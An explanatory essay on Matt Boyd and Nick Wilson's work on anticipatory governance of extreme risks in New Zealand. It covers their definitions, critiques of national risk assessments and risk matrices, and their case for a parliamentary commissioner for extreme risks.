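# Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson on anticipatory governance of catastrophic and existential risks

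## Who Boyd and Wilson are, and what they mean by extreme risk and anticipatory governance

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson are New Zealand researchers who study catastrophes large enough to kill a substantial share of humanity, and what a small island country could do about them. In November 2021 they published *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* in *Policy Quarterly*, a public policy journal from Victoria University of Wellington. They argued that New Zealand had no institution able to look for such catastrophes in advance, compare them and make sure someone acted on them. They proposed an independent parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks to do this work.

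Boyd has a doctorate in philosophy and works on health, technology and catastrophic risk through his company, Adapt Research. He also heads Islands for the Future of Humanity, a charity concerned with how island nations might get through a global disaster. Wilson, a research professor of public health at the University of Otago, Wellington, has a background as a public health physician and worked for years on tobacco control. The university now lists severe pandemics and nuclear war as his main interests. Boyd and Wilson funded the 2021 research themselves and declared no competing interests.

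In the article, Boyd and Wilson describe the risks, then give seven reasons why governments handle them badly, including short-term thinking, secrecy and the lack of anyone accountable. They look at what New Zealand already had in place and judge it inadequate. From the seven problems they derive seven features that a competent body would need, and they compare eight possible bodies against those features. The article contains no new data, so its argument depends on whether they have identified the problems correctly and whether their solution follows from those problems.

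It belongs to a series of joint papers. In *Existential Risks* (2018), Boyd and Wilson wanted the government to find out how much New Zealanders value people not yet born. In 2020 they wrote about artificial intelligence, and in *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers* they reported that nuclear war accounted for 67 of the 97 mentions of existential risk they found in United Nations documents. They then wrote papers on islands as refuges, one with funding from the Effective Altruism Long-term Future Fund, according to the University of Otago. In 2023 they criticised the methods of national risk assessments. They returned to *Policy Quarterly* with *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (2025), which comments on a government draft about hazards.

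### What counts as an extreme risk

In their 2021 article, Boyd and Wilson define a global catastrophic risk as one that could kill 10% or more of the human population, do trillions of dollars of damage, or both. About 7.9 billion people were alive in 2021, so 10% was nearly 800 million. Existential risks are the worst of these, and could cause the premature extinction of humanity or permanently and drastically destroy its potential, a wording that Boyd and Wilson take from the philosopher Toby Ord. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but never recover what they lost. Boyd and Wilson use "extreme risk" to cover both global catastrophic and existential risks.

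They name sixteen hazards. Three are biological: pandemics, bioweapons and laboratory accidents. Four come from other technologies: artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons, nanotechnology and geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate). The list also includes nuclear winter, climate change, ecosystem collapse, a global agricultural shortfall and "creeping totalitarianism". The rest come from nature: supervolcanic eruptions, asteroid or comet strikes, coronal mass ejections (eruptions from the Sun that can disable electrical grids) and interstellar events such as gamma-ray bursts. They add a final entry for risks that nobody has yet identified.

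These hazards range from a sudden asteroid strike to the gradual spread of totalitarianism. A global agricultural shortfall is more a result than a cause, since several of the others could produce it. Boyd and Wilson include results because they want governments to plan for harmful conditions, such as blocked sunlight or a failed electricity supply, whatever events caused them.

Three cases show how the definitions work in practice, and where they are loose.

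A large earthquake in New Zealand would not be an extreme risk in Boyd and Wilson's sense. The country has about five million people, less than 0.1% of humanity, so even an earthquake that killed all of them would fall far short of the 10% line. Figures from the 2018 paper allow a rough check of the damage. It used an output of about NZ$45,000 per person and a future population of six million, which makes NZ$270 billion a year. An earthquake would have to destroy more than seven years of that output to cost even NZ$2 trillion.

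That result is a little awkward because the definition measures harm to the world, whereas a New Zealand government answers to New Zealanders. A disaster that ruined the country but spared everyone else would fall outside the definition. In *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, a 2023 response to proposals on critical infrastructure, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues urged officials not to let familiar floods and earthquakes bias them. They wrote that New Zealand copes well with those hazards but neglects global risks. This is a fair argument about where to spend additional money, but it does not make "extreme" mean "extreme for New Zealand", and the difference matters when the proposal is for a national office.

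Covid-19 is the borderline case. By June 2023 it had caused 27 million excess deaths, on the figure Boyd and Wilson use, and many trillions of dollars of harm. The deaths are about a third of one per cent of humanity, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The financial harm is enough on its own, because the definition joins deaths and damage with "and/or". But the 2008 financial crisis also cost trillions, and financial crises are not on the list of hazards. Read literally, the damage clause covers far more than Boyd and Wilson seem to intend. A better reason to include pandemics is that one much worse than Covid-19 could kill a tenth of humanity.

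Nuclear winter meets the 10% threshold, at least in its severe forms. Burning cities would loft soot into the stratosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. In the modelling summarised by Boyd and Wilson (2022) in *Putin and the Bomb*, a war between India and Pakistan with up to 100 bombs might put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and a full-scale war between the United States and Russia as much as 150 million. In the larger case, average global temperature would fall by 8 to 9 degrees Celsius over a decade. Yields of major crops and marine fish could drop by 79% worldwide over the first five years, and billions of people would be at risk of starvation. Boyd and Wilson call the 150-million-tonne case probably unrealistic, since it assumes that the combatants use almost every warhead in existence. However, a much less severe nuclear winter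 could still meet the 10% threshold.

Whether nuclear winter is also existential is harder to say. The 2021 article lists it among the existential catastrophes that could happen unexpectedly soon. It also lists it among the threats that New Zealand has a relative advantage in surviving, and presents this advantage as a way of ensuring that humanity continues. If some people do survive there, humanity will not be extinct, so nuclear winter would count as existential only because the survivors might never rebuild. The 2018 paper required only that an event could end organised human civilisation. Under the later wording, the loss must be permanent, which climate models cannot establish.

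Years of isolation and shortages may be a bigger problem for New Zealand than the cold. Wilson told RNZ, the country's public broadcaster, that they were the greatest danger (*Do we really need to prepare for nuclear war?*, 2022). The country's food exports could feed four times its population, but farmers and distributors need imported diesel and machine parts. Preddey, Kjellström and colleagues (1982) had already expected the loss of trading partners to hurt New Zealand more than fallout would. They wrote *Future Contingencies 4. Nuclear Disaster*, where this appears, for the Commission for the Future, a government body.

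### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance means looking for future harms and acting on them before they occur. Boyd and Wilson do not formally define the phrase, but they describe what it involves in their opening paragraph. A government should bring the probability of catastrophe as close to zero as possible. It should analyze foreseeable harms early and prevent them. For harms it cannot foresee, it has to rely on good decision procedures, general resilience and the ability to adapt once something happens.

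Emergency response starts later, when the flood or the outbreak has begun. It improves with repetition, so a country that has many earthquakes gets better at handling them. But nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, and even a recoverable catastrophe might come only once in several centuries. Some precautions would also take decades to put in place, so a government that waits for the first sign of trouble will be too late to use them. Boyd and Wilson would keep emergency response, but they argue that it cannot manage extreme risks.

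Anticipatory governance is easy to confuse with general futures work, because both involve thinking about the long term. Finland's parliament has a 17-member Committee for the Future, and the Finnish government's 2018 report on the future dealt with the future of work. The Scottish parliament's think tank, the Scottish Futures Forum, has concentrated on climate change and work up to about 2030. Such work describes how society may change, for better or worse, but need not oblige anyone to act. Boyd and Wilson want someone to search for the worst outcomes, estimate their probability and impact, and say who is responsible for reducing them. They looked at futures bodies and programmes in several countries and found that many paid too little attention to extreme risk.

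Their main example of what happens without anticipation is Covid-19. Boyd and Wilson call the pandemic a "black elephant", a catastrophe that experts widely predicted but everyone else ignored or did not mention. Some commentators called it a "black swan" instead, Nassim Taleb's term for a surprising event that has a major effect and seems explicable only afterwards. But after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, experts had described coronavirus pandemics as a "time bomb". New Zealand's pandemic plan still concentrated on influenza, and the country's decision makers had not considered closing the border and holding arrivals in managed quarantine, the measures that proved most effective.

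The label matters to the argument because better foresight would not have helped much if Covid-19 had been a true surprise, and the lesson would be to build general resilience. If the risk was known and ignored, the institutions were at fault, and a different one might have done better. Boyd and Wilson suggest that such an institution could have defined the risk as "pandemic" instead of "influenza pandemic", and used red-teaming, in which independent experts attack a plan to find its weak points. A red team that asked about the worst plausible pathogen would have had to think about the border.

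The example shows a real planning failure. The missing border option is the stronger evidence of it, because border closure would also help against a severe influenza. The article describes a black elephant as "extremely likely", but that phrase needs a time span. In *Putin and the Bomb* Boyd and Wilson cite an estimate that a pandemic like Covid-19 comes about once in 59 years, which is a little under 2% in any one year and somewhat better than even odds over fifty years. Experts could say that such a pandemic would come, but not that it would come in 2020.

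Officials were not alone in fixating on influenza. In 2005, two years after SARS, Wilson co-wrote at least three papers on the likely effects of the next influenza pandemic. Influenza was a sensible thing to worry about, but his attention to it suggests that bringing in experts would not by itself have widened the plan. It also supports Boyd and Wilson's insistence that somebody should have the specific job of looking for what the experts have left out.

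New Zealand's improvised response to Covid-19 worked, which could suggest that adaptable government matters more than foresight. Boyd and Wilson's best answer is that a faster or deadlier pathogen would have left less time to improvise, and that a government cannot fix a collapse in fuel imports or a failed harvest with a decision taken in a week. Covid-19 is good evidence that governments neglect a threat with recent precedents. It is reasonable to infer that they also neglect threats with no precedent, but Covid-19 is not direct evidence of that.

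### The New Zealand institutions

The proposal relies on a few institutions that foreign readers may not know. New Zealanders elect a single-chamber Parliament every three years, and ministers come from among its members.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises the prime minister and coordinates work across other departments. It leads the national risk system and keeps the National Risk Register, the official list of nationally significant hazards and threats. In 2021 the register was secret. DPMC's closeness to the prime minister gives it influence but, in Boyd and Wilson's view, also exposes its risk work to political pressure.

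A select committee is a small group of members of Parliament who examine proposed laws and hold inquiries, and it can question officials in public. But its members have their own agendas and face an election at least every three years.

Boyd and Wilson modelled their proposed commissioner on the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, which is an office of Parliament. Such an office reports to Parliament and not to the government, so ministers cannot direct its findings. The environment commissioner has wide powers to investigate environmental matters and publishes independent advice, but cannot make the government follow it. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that governments sometimes seem to ignore this advice.

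Long-term insights briefings were new when Boyd and Wilson wrote. The Public Service Act 2020 requires the head of every government department to publish one at least every three years, independently of ministers. Each briefing must look at least ten years ahead and set out trends, risks and opportunities, with options for dealing with them. The first were due in Parliament in June 2022. In a summary of their article for the Public Health Communication Centre, a research group that Wilson now co-directs, Boyd and Wilson welcomed the briefings but pointed to two gaps in the rules. A department need not cover everything in its portfolio, and it may leave out issues already being worked on. Each department also writes about its own field, and the Act gave nobody the task of reading all the briefings and deciding which risks should come first.

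## Why national risk assessments leave out the largest risks

Governments that compare their risks usually do so through a national risk assessment. Officials judge how likely each serious danger to the country is and how much harm it would do, then use the results to decide what to prepare for. In a March 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson found that governments rarely explain the assumptions behind these results and leave out nearly all of the largest risks. The omissions matter more to the case for a new institution, because officials who use the assessment to allocate money and attention will not consider a risk it leaves out.

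### How an assessment works

Switzerland is a good example because it publishes its method, in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026). Officials first compile a catalogue of hazards that could realistically occur in Switzerland, would have a significant impact there and fall within the work of civil protection. In the latest round, they picked 44 of these for detailed study. For each hazard they outline three scenarios, called significant, major and extreme. For earthquakes, these have magnitudes of about 5.5, 6.5 and 7.0. Experts rate only the major scenario, so that they compare all hazards at the same level of intensity.

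Between six and 25 experts then meet to estimate how often the major scenario would occur and what damage it would do. They write down their estimates first, to avoid influencing one another. Those with the lowest and highest figures explain their reasons, and everyone may revise before the group settles on a value. The damage estimate covers twelve indicators, from deaths to lost confidence in the government, and officials convert all of them into Swiss francs, counting each death as 7.4 million francs.

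Multiplying a risk's likelihood by its total damage gives its expected loss per year. By this measure, pandemics and electricity shortages are by far Switzerland's greatest risks, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026).

Most governments show their results in a risk matrix, a chart with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. They typically divide it into boxes, coloured from blue or green for the mildest risks to red or purple for the worst. Each box covers a wide range on both axes. Suppose one box holds events that happen between once in 10 and once in 100 years and kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people. An event that kills 1,500 people once in 80 years and an event that kills 7,500 people once in 20 years both belong in that box, but the first has an expected annual harm of about 19 deaths and the second has 375, twenty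 times as many.

Boyd and Wilson plotted six invented risks, labelled A to F, on a risk matrix. Three fell in the top-priority corner, although risk D had twenty times the expected deaths of risk B. A reader might notice the difference on a chart with numbered scales, but the matrix's colours would hide it. Boyd and Wilson would replace the matrix with a list of risks in order of expected harm.

### Assumptions that change the order

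An ordered list has its own problem, because the order depends on choices that readers seldom see. Boyd and Wilson varied four of these choices for their six risks:

- the scenario, which could be a challenging case or the worst case;
- the time horizon, one year or 50 years;
- the discount rate, the percentage by which each year of delay reduces the weight of a future harm, at 0% or 3%;
- the decision rule, which turns the estimates into a ranking.

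The ranking changed in seven of the eight analyses. Because the six risks are hypothetical, this shows that assumptions can reorder a list, but not how sensitive any real government's list is to them.

Real figures help to show which assumptions matter. New Zealand's public register gives no likelihoods, as Boyd and Wilson (2026) complained in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, but DPMC's *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025) has estimates for a few hazards. The last column below multiplies these estimates together as a rough illustration, and this calculation is not DPMC's.

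| Scenario | Chance in any year | Deaths in New Zealand | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1 in 25 | 15,000 to 27,000 | 600 to 1,080 |
| Severe pandemic | 1 in 200 | 375,000 to 450,000 | 1,875 to 2,250 |
| Tsunami | 1 in 500 | 33,000 | 66 |

The severe pandemic is one-eighth as likely as the ordinary one, but its expected annual harm is roughly two to four times as high. An assessment that used only the more common pandemic as its scenario would therefore miss most of the expected harm.

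The ranking also depends on the decision rule. The ordinary pandemic ranks far above the tsunami by expected deaths. But a government whose priority was to avoid the largest single loss would put the tsunami first, because it would kill 33,000 people, while the ordinary pandemic would kill at most 27,000.

Discounting has much less effect. Over fifty years, every figure in the last column is multiplied by 50 without discounting and by about 26 at a 3% discount rate. The order stays the same because a single discount rate scales all constant yearly risks alike. The rate can change the order only if some risks grow or shrink over time, as the risk from a new technology might.

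A longer time horizon can also reduce the ratio between the probabilities of common and rare events. This happens when an analyst asks whether an event will happen at least once, because common events soon become almost certain. The ordinary pandemic is 20 times as likely as the tsunami in any one year, but only about nine times as likely to happen at least once in fifty years.

This suggests that the scenario and the decision rule did more than the discount rate to reorder Boyd and Wilson's six risks, unless the risks' yearly probabilities changed over time. It also suggests that public debate would be most useful on the choice of scenarios. People argue a great deal about discounting, but the choice of which pandemic to assess may affect the result more.

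### The missing catastrophes

Boyd and Wilson looked at five national risk assessments and found few or no extreme risks in each. They drew the same conclusion from Kevin Kohler's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* (2023), a comparison of nine European countries from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich. The two reviews cover at most fourteen assessments, so they leave out most of the world, but the pattern is consistent. Norway came closest to an exception. Its assessment includes a sentence about a large volcanic eruption that could cool the Earth by several degrees, but doesn't discuss how that would affect the rest of the world.

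The Swiss documents show how a careful government can leave out catastrophes without deciding to ignore them. Their volcanic scenario is an eruption abroad that disrupts European air traffic for several days. Boyd and Wilson note that an eruption on the scale of Mount Tambora in 1815, which could devastate farming worldwide, has about a 1 in 625 chance of happening in any year. The meteorite scenario is also limited to an explosion over one populated area, with a shock wave that affects an area of 150 by 200 kilometres.

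Assessments also leave out larger risks when they rate only the middle scenario. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Sonnensturm* (2026) outlines an extreme solar storm 50% stronger than the one that experts rated. The rated storm would kill about 25 people in Switzerland, but nobody estimated the effects of the extreme one.

The scale for deaths also limits the assessment. Its top class is "over 10,000", and officials treat an entry in that class as 17,000 deaths unless the experts give an exact figure. A disaster that killed a million people could therefore get the same value as one that killed 15,000. Boyd and Wilson found the top classes seriously inadequate when they applied the Swiss method in a workshop on how a nuclear war might affect a country outside the fighting.

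Deliberate acts are even harder to assess. The Swiss experts estimate only how plausible an attack or a war is, not how often one would occur, and expected loss per year cannot be calculated from a plausibility score. Armed conflict is among the most damaging hazards they studied, but it does not appear in the top ten by expected loss. The same problem would arise with nuclear war.

Switzerland therefore already ranks many of its risks by expected harm, much as Boyd and Wilson recommend, but extreme risks are still missing. A better formula can't rank a risk if nobody has written a scenario for it, so omission is the more serious of the two faults and also the easier one to correct.

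Kohler notes that the European Commission recommends that national risk assessments include any risk, however rare, whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of national income, and that they ideally look 25 to 35 years ahead. Any extreme risk would easily exceed that threshold. Yet many assessments leave out unlikely events and look less than five years ahead.

The United States has shown that a government can include the largest risks in its assessments. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and covered artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

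But listing a hazard does not ensure that governments prepare for it, as Covid-19 showed. Lidén (2021), in *National Risk Assessments*, observed that European assessments had consistently focused on pandemics while public attention was on terrorism. Yet Kohler found that Covid-19 exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most of them. By Boyd and Wilson's count, even Covid-19's official death toll makes up 95% of all disaster deaths this century. Governments that had pandemics on their lists were often badly prepared anyway.

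The United Kingdom has drawn both kinds of criticism. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which drew on twelve interviews with civil servants, Hilton told a parliamentary inquiry that the British assessment did not sufficiently explore risks that are improbable but severe, or whose likelihood is hard to estimate. In *What the Latest European Risk Analysis Conference Means for Global Risk*, Boyd (2026) discussed a complaint from Toby Harris, chair of the UK's National Preparedness Commission, that the 2025 British register lists 89 acute risks but contains almost nothing about how to reduce them.

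### From future people to people alive now

Boyd and Wilson have changed how they argue that extreme risks deserve priority. Their earlier case relied heavily on people not yet born. In 2018 they calculated how many years of life New Zealanders could lose over the next thousand years if a catastrophe ended the country's future. They assumed a stable population of six million from 2040.

With a discount rate of 1%, a year of life a century from now counts for 37% of a year today. The total was 585 million life-years, 70 million for people already alive and 515 million for people not yet born. At 3%, which Boyd and Wilson thought probably too high, a year of life a century away counts for only 5%. The total fell to 186 million, with 53 million for people already alive. The discount rate greatly affects how much future generations count, though it hardly affects the order of constant yearly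 risks.

They then valued each life-year at NZ$45,000 and assumed a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the next year. With the 1% rate, it would be rational for New Zealand to spend up to NZ$26 billion to eliminate that one year's risk, or about NZ$3 billion if only people alive now are counted. Neither figure is a budget, because the 0.1% was an example and New Zealand cannot eliminate the risk of nuclear war at any price. It can spend money to reduce the risk slightly or to improve its chance of coping.

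By 2023 Boyd and Wilson thought that appealing to distant generations was unnecessary and might even keep extreme risks off the agenda. They argued instead from harm to people already alive. They wrote that even over a single year, several existential risks appear to have greater expected harm than all the other risks that governments commonly assess. The comparison is cautious in one respect, because they counted only the existential version of each catastrophe and ignored the milder, more likely ones.

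An event that killed all five million New Zealanders would match the tsunami's 66 expected deaths a year if its yearly chance were about 1 in 76,000. Someone could think human extinction very improbable and still accept that figure. To match the severe pandemic, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 2,700 a year, or nearly 4% over a century. Many people who study these risks would accept that estimate for all of them combined, but it is much bolder for any one of them.

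So the 2023 argument is strong when it compares extreme risks with familiar natural hazards, but weaker when it compares them with a severe pandemic. The claim about "all other risks" is plausible largely because most assessments include only milder pandemics. This barely weakens the case for including extreme risks, since a severe pandemic is almost one itself, but Boyd and Wilson cannot assume which risk would rank first.

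Expected harm alone also doesn't determine how much a government should spend on a risk. The 2018 article named two other considerations, the capacity to reduce the risk and the cost of doing so. A government may therefore be right to fund work on a modest risk that it can halve cheaply before work on a huge risk that it can barely reduce.

### Whether such uncertain risks can be ranked

Boyd and Wilson answer the objection that the probabilities are guesses by arguing that governments already accept guesses for the risks on their lists. Their best example, which they take from Kohler, is the Swiss estimate of the annual probability of a severe solar storm, which was 1 in 80 in the 2015 assessment and 1 in 1,700 in the 2020 one. The Federal Office for Civil Protection explained in 2020 that new findings showed such storms were much rarer than it had assumed. Boyd and Wilson mention later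 tree-ring evidence suggesting that large storms might be more common after all.

This is a good reply to anyone who would exclude nuclear winter as too uncertain but keep solar storms. It also weakens the proposal to rank risks by expected harm. The Swiss estimate changed by a factor of 21, slightly more than the gap between risks D and B that the coloured matrix had hidden. If one revision can move a risk that far, a ranking that looks precise may be no more trustworthy than the matrix.

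Human extinction also differs in kind from solar storms, because scientists can use the physical traces of past storms to improve their estimates but have no record of past human extinctions. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a chapter on estimating existential risk, discusses the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that nobody can test predictions of extinction by experiment.

Specialists disagree about whether to assign probabilities in this position. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012) argues that strict uncertainty leaves no firm basis for probabilities, even if a method can always produce a number. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024), a study of expert judgement about melting ice sheets, takes the opposite view. It treats scarce data and untested models as normal in risk analysis and notes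 that experts have been quantifying the resulting uncertainty for over 50 years. It warns that "deep uncertainty" can become an excuse for unstructured discussion, when analysts could be checking experts' probabilities against known outcomes and giving more weight to the experts who do well.

Supporters of the second view seem right that refusing to estimate a risk does not avoid judgement. A government that leaves nuclear winter out of its assessment in practice treats the risk as negligible. But a good record on ice sheets or earthquakes is only weak evidence that someone can forecast a nuclear war, and even weaker evidence that they can forecast dangers without precedent. Estimates for extreme risks are probably good enough to show that a risk belongs on the list, because the break-even chance is often very low, but they are not precise enough to determine whether it should rank third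 or seventh.

Another objection concerns values. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk for its use of expected value under uncertainty. They also argue that defining existential risk as a loss of value ties the field to one group's idea of what is valuable. Boyd and Wilson's definition is open to this criticism because it refers to humanity's potential. Their 2023 argument is less open to it, since almost everyone agrees that the deaths of living people are bad. But counting only deaths is also a choice about what to value, and the Swiss also count damaged ecosystems and lost cultural heritage.

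Lidén (2022), in *A better foundation for national security?*, worries about who makes such choices and warns that the dream of securing society through comprehensive assessments can resemble undemocratic state control. Boyd and Wilson largely share the concern. They want people to debate the assumptions first, then the evidence, and only then the priorities, and they proposed a free online tool that would let the public see how different assumptions change the results. In *What the Latest European Risk Analysis Conference Means for Global Risk*, Boyd went further and argued that a government cannot carry out an assessment and consult the public afterwards, because values enter from the start. Involving the public early answers the complaint about hidden values fairly well, since a citizens' assembly can choose, for example, the time horizon. It does little to improve the probability estimates,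 because the assembly has no special insight into the chance of nuclear war.

Perhaps for this reason, Boyd and Wilson have recently put less weight on ranking hazards. In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story* (2026), Boyd called for a "hazard-agnostic" national vulnerability register. It would start with what a country must keep running, such as food, water, fuel and communications, and then list what could make each fail. This builds on the interest in harmful conditions in Boyd and Wilson's 2021 article. Officials could use the register to plan for a loss of imported fuel without agreeing on the probability of each cause.

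The approach suits risks that nobody can estimate well, though researchers are still working out how to do it. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (2026) lists better methods for tracing consequences from one system to another as a research priority. The approach also still needs some estimate of likelihood. A government that decides to store fuel must choose whether to store enough for three months or three years, and that depends on how likely it thinks the longer interruption is.

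## The case for a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks

Officials could add the missing catastrophes to New Zealand's risk register without any new institution. In their 2021 article, Boyd and Wilson argue that this would not be enough, because governments will manage such risks badly unless someone designs an institution for the purpose. Their argument for a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks has four steps:

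1. Anyone who tries to govern extreme risks meets seven problems.
2. A competent body would therefore need seven features, one to overcome each problem.
3. No existing New Zealand body has all seven.
4. Parliament could design a new body that does.

### Seven problems and seven features

The first problem is that governments fail to anticipate extreme risks. They favour the near term, and planners tend to prepare for what has happened before, as they did when they wrote a pandemic plan for influenza alone. Boyd and Wilson add that the usual aim of making a risk "as low as reasonably practical" may be too weak when there is no second chance. Several policymakers interviewed for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* described the governance of these risks as highly reactive, and a senior adviser recalled that the United States had changed its thinking about threats only after the attacks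 of September 11. But Wilson, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *The need for long-term thinking*, also blame short-term policymaking for the neglect of ordinary disease prevention, which an office for extreme risks would not fix.

Centralisation matters because nobody can set priorities among risks without seeing them together. New Zealand's security agencies, local bodies and scientific agencies traditionally assessed risks separately, according to a 2017 United Nations report that Boyd and Wilson cite. Every department also thinks its own risks are important.

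A government with a complete list of risks could still fail to coordinate action among departments, companies and other countries. The article offers the least support for this point, with no New Zealand example and only the general argument that markets supply too little of anything that benefits the whole world.

One example of politicisation is *Understanding Risk*, a series of reports from the office of the prime minister's chief science adviser, which ended when Peter Gluckman's term as adviser finished and the government changed. Officials may also avoid studying an embarrassing risk because they fear that a journalist will request the documents. In *Investment in mitigating risk is always a difficult Government decision*, Gluckman, who served three prime ministers over nine years, recalls "multiple hesitancies" among officials and politicians when he pressed for a better risk system.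 But he exempts the prime ministers, which suggests that closeness to the prime minister may be less of a danger than Boyd and Wilson fear.

The article uses terrorism to illustrate the case for transparency. After the Christchurch mosque attacks of 2019, a partial summary of the terrorism entry in the secret register was released in response to a media request. It rated the threat "very high", but the public could not tell what the rating had been before the attacks. By contrast, people who thought the Climate Change Commission had made a calculation error were able to challenge it in court in 2021.

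Adaptation is hard because technology changes quickly and institutions are better at defending their procedures than questioning them. Boyd and Wilson accept that some rigidity is useful, since a precaution that takes thirty years to build needs people who will stick to it.

The last problem is accountability. Nobody is responsible for overseeing many of the threats that cut across departments, and the future people who might suffer most have no voice. Gluckman, who directs the University of Auckland think tank Koi Tū, says in its release *Rethink needed about how Governments manage risk* that if a risk is not on the register, "no one can hold you accountable".

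These problems are real, and the evidence for most of them is good. Boyd and Wilson conclude from them that a body should be anticipatory, central, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. These features are harder to assess, because each is little more than the absence of a problem. Few people would object to any of them, but that doesn't mean a single body must have them all. One office could coordinate departments while another checked its work in public. Boyd and Wilson come close to accepting this when they write that the ideal approach might be "an integrated package of measures". They present the commissioner as a first step towards that package.

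### What the commissioner would do

The commissioner would be chosen for their understanding of extreme risks and would lead a well-funded office of Parliament. A law would define the office's mandate, guarantee its funding and require regular public reports. Boyd and Wilson want these protections because a new government can ignore or abolish an agency it dislikes. The protections would make that more awkward, but a later Parliament could still repeal the law.

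The article lists 33 functions for the responsible body. The central one is to estimate the likelihood and impact of each catastrophe, find out what reducing the risk would cost, and rank the risks by how much expected harm the country could avoid.

Staff would also search for risks that nobody has noticed, including any that arise from the structure of government. They would run exercises in which department heads face events far worse than any in the historical record, and they would examine major decisions that a later government could not reverse. They would publish unredacted reports covering at least the next 50 years. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge elsewhere in the article that there are arguments for withholding some highly sensitive details from a risk register. Those arguments also apply to the commissioner's reports, since a full account of the country's vulnerability to a biological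 attack could help an attacker.

The commissioner would also help departments with the risk sections of their long-term insights briefings. Boyd and Wilson argue that chief executives will need this help because New Zealand has few think tanks or large companies that study the long term.

Boyd and Wilson also expect the objection that New Zealand is too small to prevent a global catastrophe. They propose concentrating on catastrophes that could start there, such as a biological accident, and on those the country has a good chance of surviving. The commissioner would work with Australia on larger projects.

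A select committee would work alongside the office. Boyd and Wilson argue that a committee would not be enough on its own, partly because Parliament has made too little use of experts, but the committee would give the commissioner's findings a regular hearing. The article does not explain in detail how the commissioner and the committee would divide the work.

### The eight options

Boyd and Wilson compare eight possible bodies, including the commissioner.

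| Option | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in DPMC | Already exists, close to the prime minister, works across departments | Secretive, open to political use, no developed long-term role |
| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Independent, with clear responsibility for one subject | Outside the core of government, so ministers could ignore the advice |
| Select committee | A lasting part of Parliament that can hold inquiries | Political and tied to elections |
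| Commission, like the Climate Change Commission | Independent advice under a legal mandate | Not central enough, and ministers could ignore the advice |
| Risk and futures team under the chief science adviser | Specialist skills that every department could use | Priorities can shift with a new adviser or government |
| Ministry for the future | Many experts in one place | Answers to a minister and would struggle to work across other ministries |
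| Auditor-General | Already exists, independent of government, wide powers | Risk would be one task among many in an office used to auditing |
| Futures advisers in every department | Builds on existing expertise | Nobody compares the risks, and familiar issues crowd out strange ones |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commission. Both a commission and a commissioner would give independent advice under a legal mandate, from outside the core of government. Yet Boyd and Wilson conclude that a commission is "not sufficiently central", while a commissioner could have all seven features "by design". If a law can make a commissioner central, it can presumably do the same for a commission.

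Boyd and Wilson compare the record of DPMC's team, including its secret register, with a plan for the commissioner. But Parliament could also improve the existing bodies, for example by requiring DPMC to publish the register or giving the Auditor-General a long-term role. Boyd and Wilson concede that other structures could work if they were designed to have the seven features, so the weaknesses of existing bodies are not enough to show that New Zealand needs a new one.

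They also favour a new office because it would have no entrenched habits and would deal only with extreme risks. The first reason is weak, since new offices soon form their own habits. The second is much better, because a team that handles floods, cyberattacks and nuclear winter will probably spend most of its time on floods and cyberattacks, however well it is designed.

This is also the best argument against giving the job to the Auditor-General. *Uncertain but Inevitable*, a 2021 report by Gluckman and his colleague Anne Bardsley, proposed an independent national risk office inside the Office of the Auditor-General, which already reports to Parliament. According to Koi Tū, the new office would maintain a public risk register and oversee how agencies manage risk in general. Gluckman and Bardsley's examples included a severe solar storm, the eruption of Whakaari/White Island and Auckland's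 2017 fuel crisis.

Boyd and Wilson agree with much of the report but think its focus on "inevitable" events is too narrow. The report leaves out artificial intelligence that does not share human aims, nuclear war and synthetic biology, which they regard as the greatest threats. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect where the office should be, since Parliament could tell a risk office under the Auditor-General to study nuclear war.

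Boyd and Wilson's worry that a focus on auditing would get in the way is reasonable, though perhaps overstated. *Strategic priority 2* in the Office of the Auditor-General's draft plan for 2025/26 includes "promoting a long-term view". The office also audits every public organisation, so it already has the reach across government that a commissioner would have to build.

Gluckman and Bardsley have since moved closer to Boyd and Wilson's position. After the storms of early 2023, they called for a national risk assessment authority. In Koi Tū's *National risk assessment authority needed to better prepare for risk*, Gluckman suggested an independent unit that would report to Parliament rather than to ministers. The main remaining disagreement is whether such a body should cover every serious risk or only the extreme ones.

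### Why a commissioner for future generations is different

Wales has had a future generations commissioner since the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The commissioner represents people not yet born in all areas of policy, and can reasonably spend a year on transport or jobs because both will affect those people. A commissioner for extreme risks would focus on extreme events, which could also kill people alive today.

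Boyd and Wilson found little overlap between the two subjects. The executive summary of the Welsh commissioner's 2020 report used the word "catastrophic" only about climate change and mass extinction. Just three documents on the commissioner's website contained the word, and none contained "existential". Counting words is a crude method, since a report can discuss pandemics without calling them catastrophic. This count also covers only the office's early years. It still suggests that a legal duty to think about the future does not by itself lead an office to study extreme risks.

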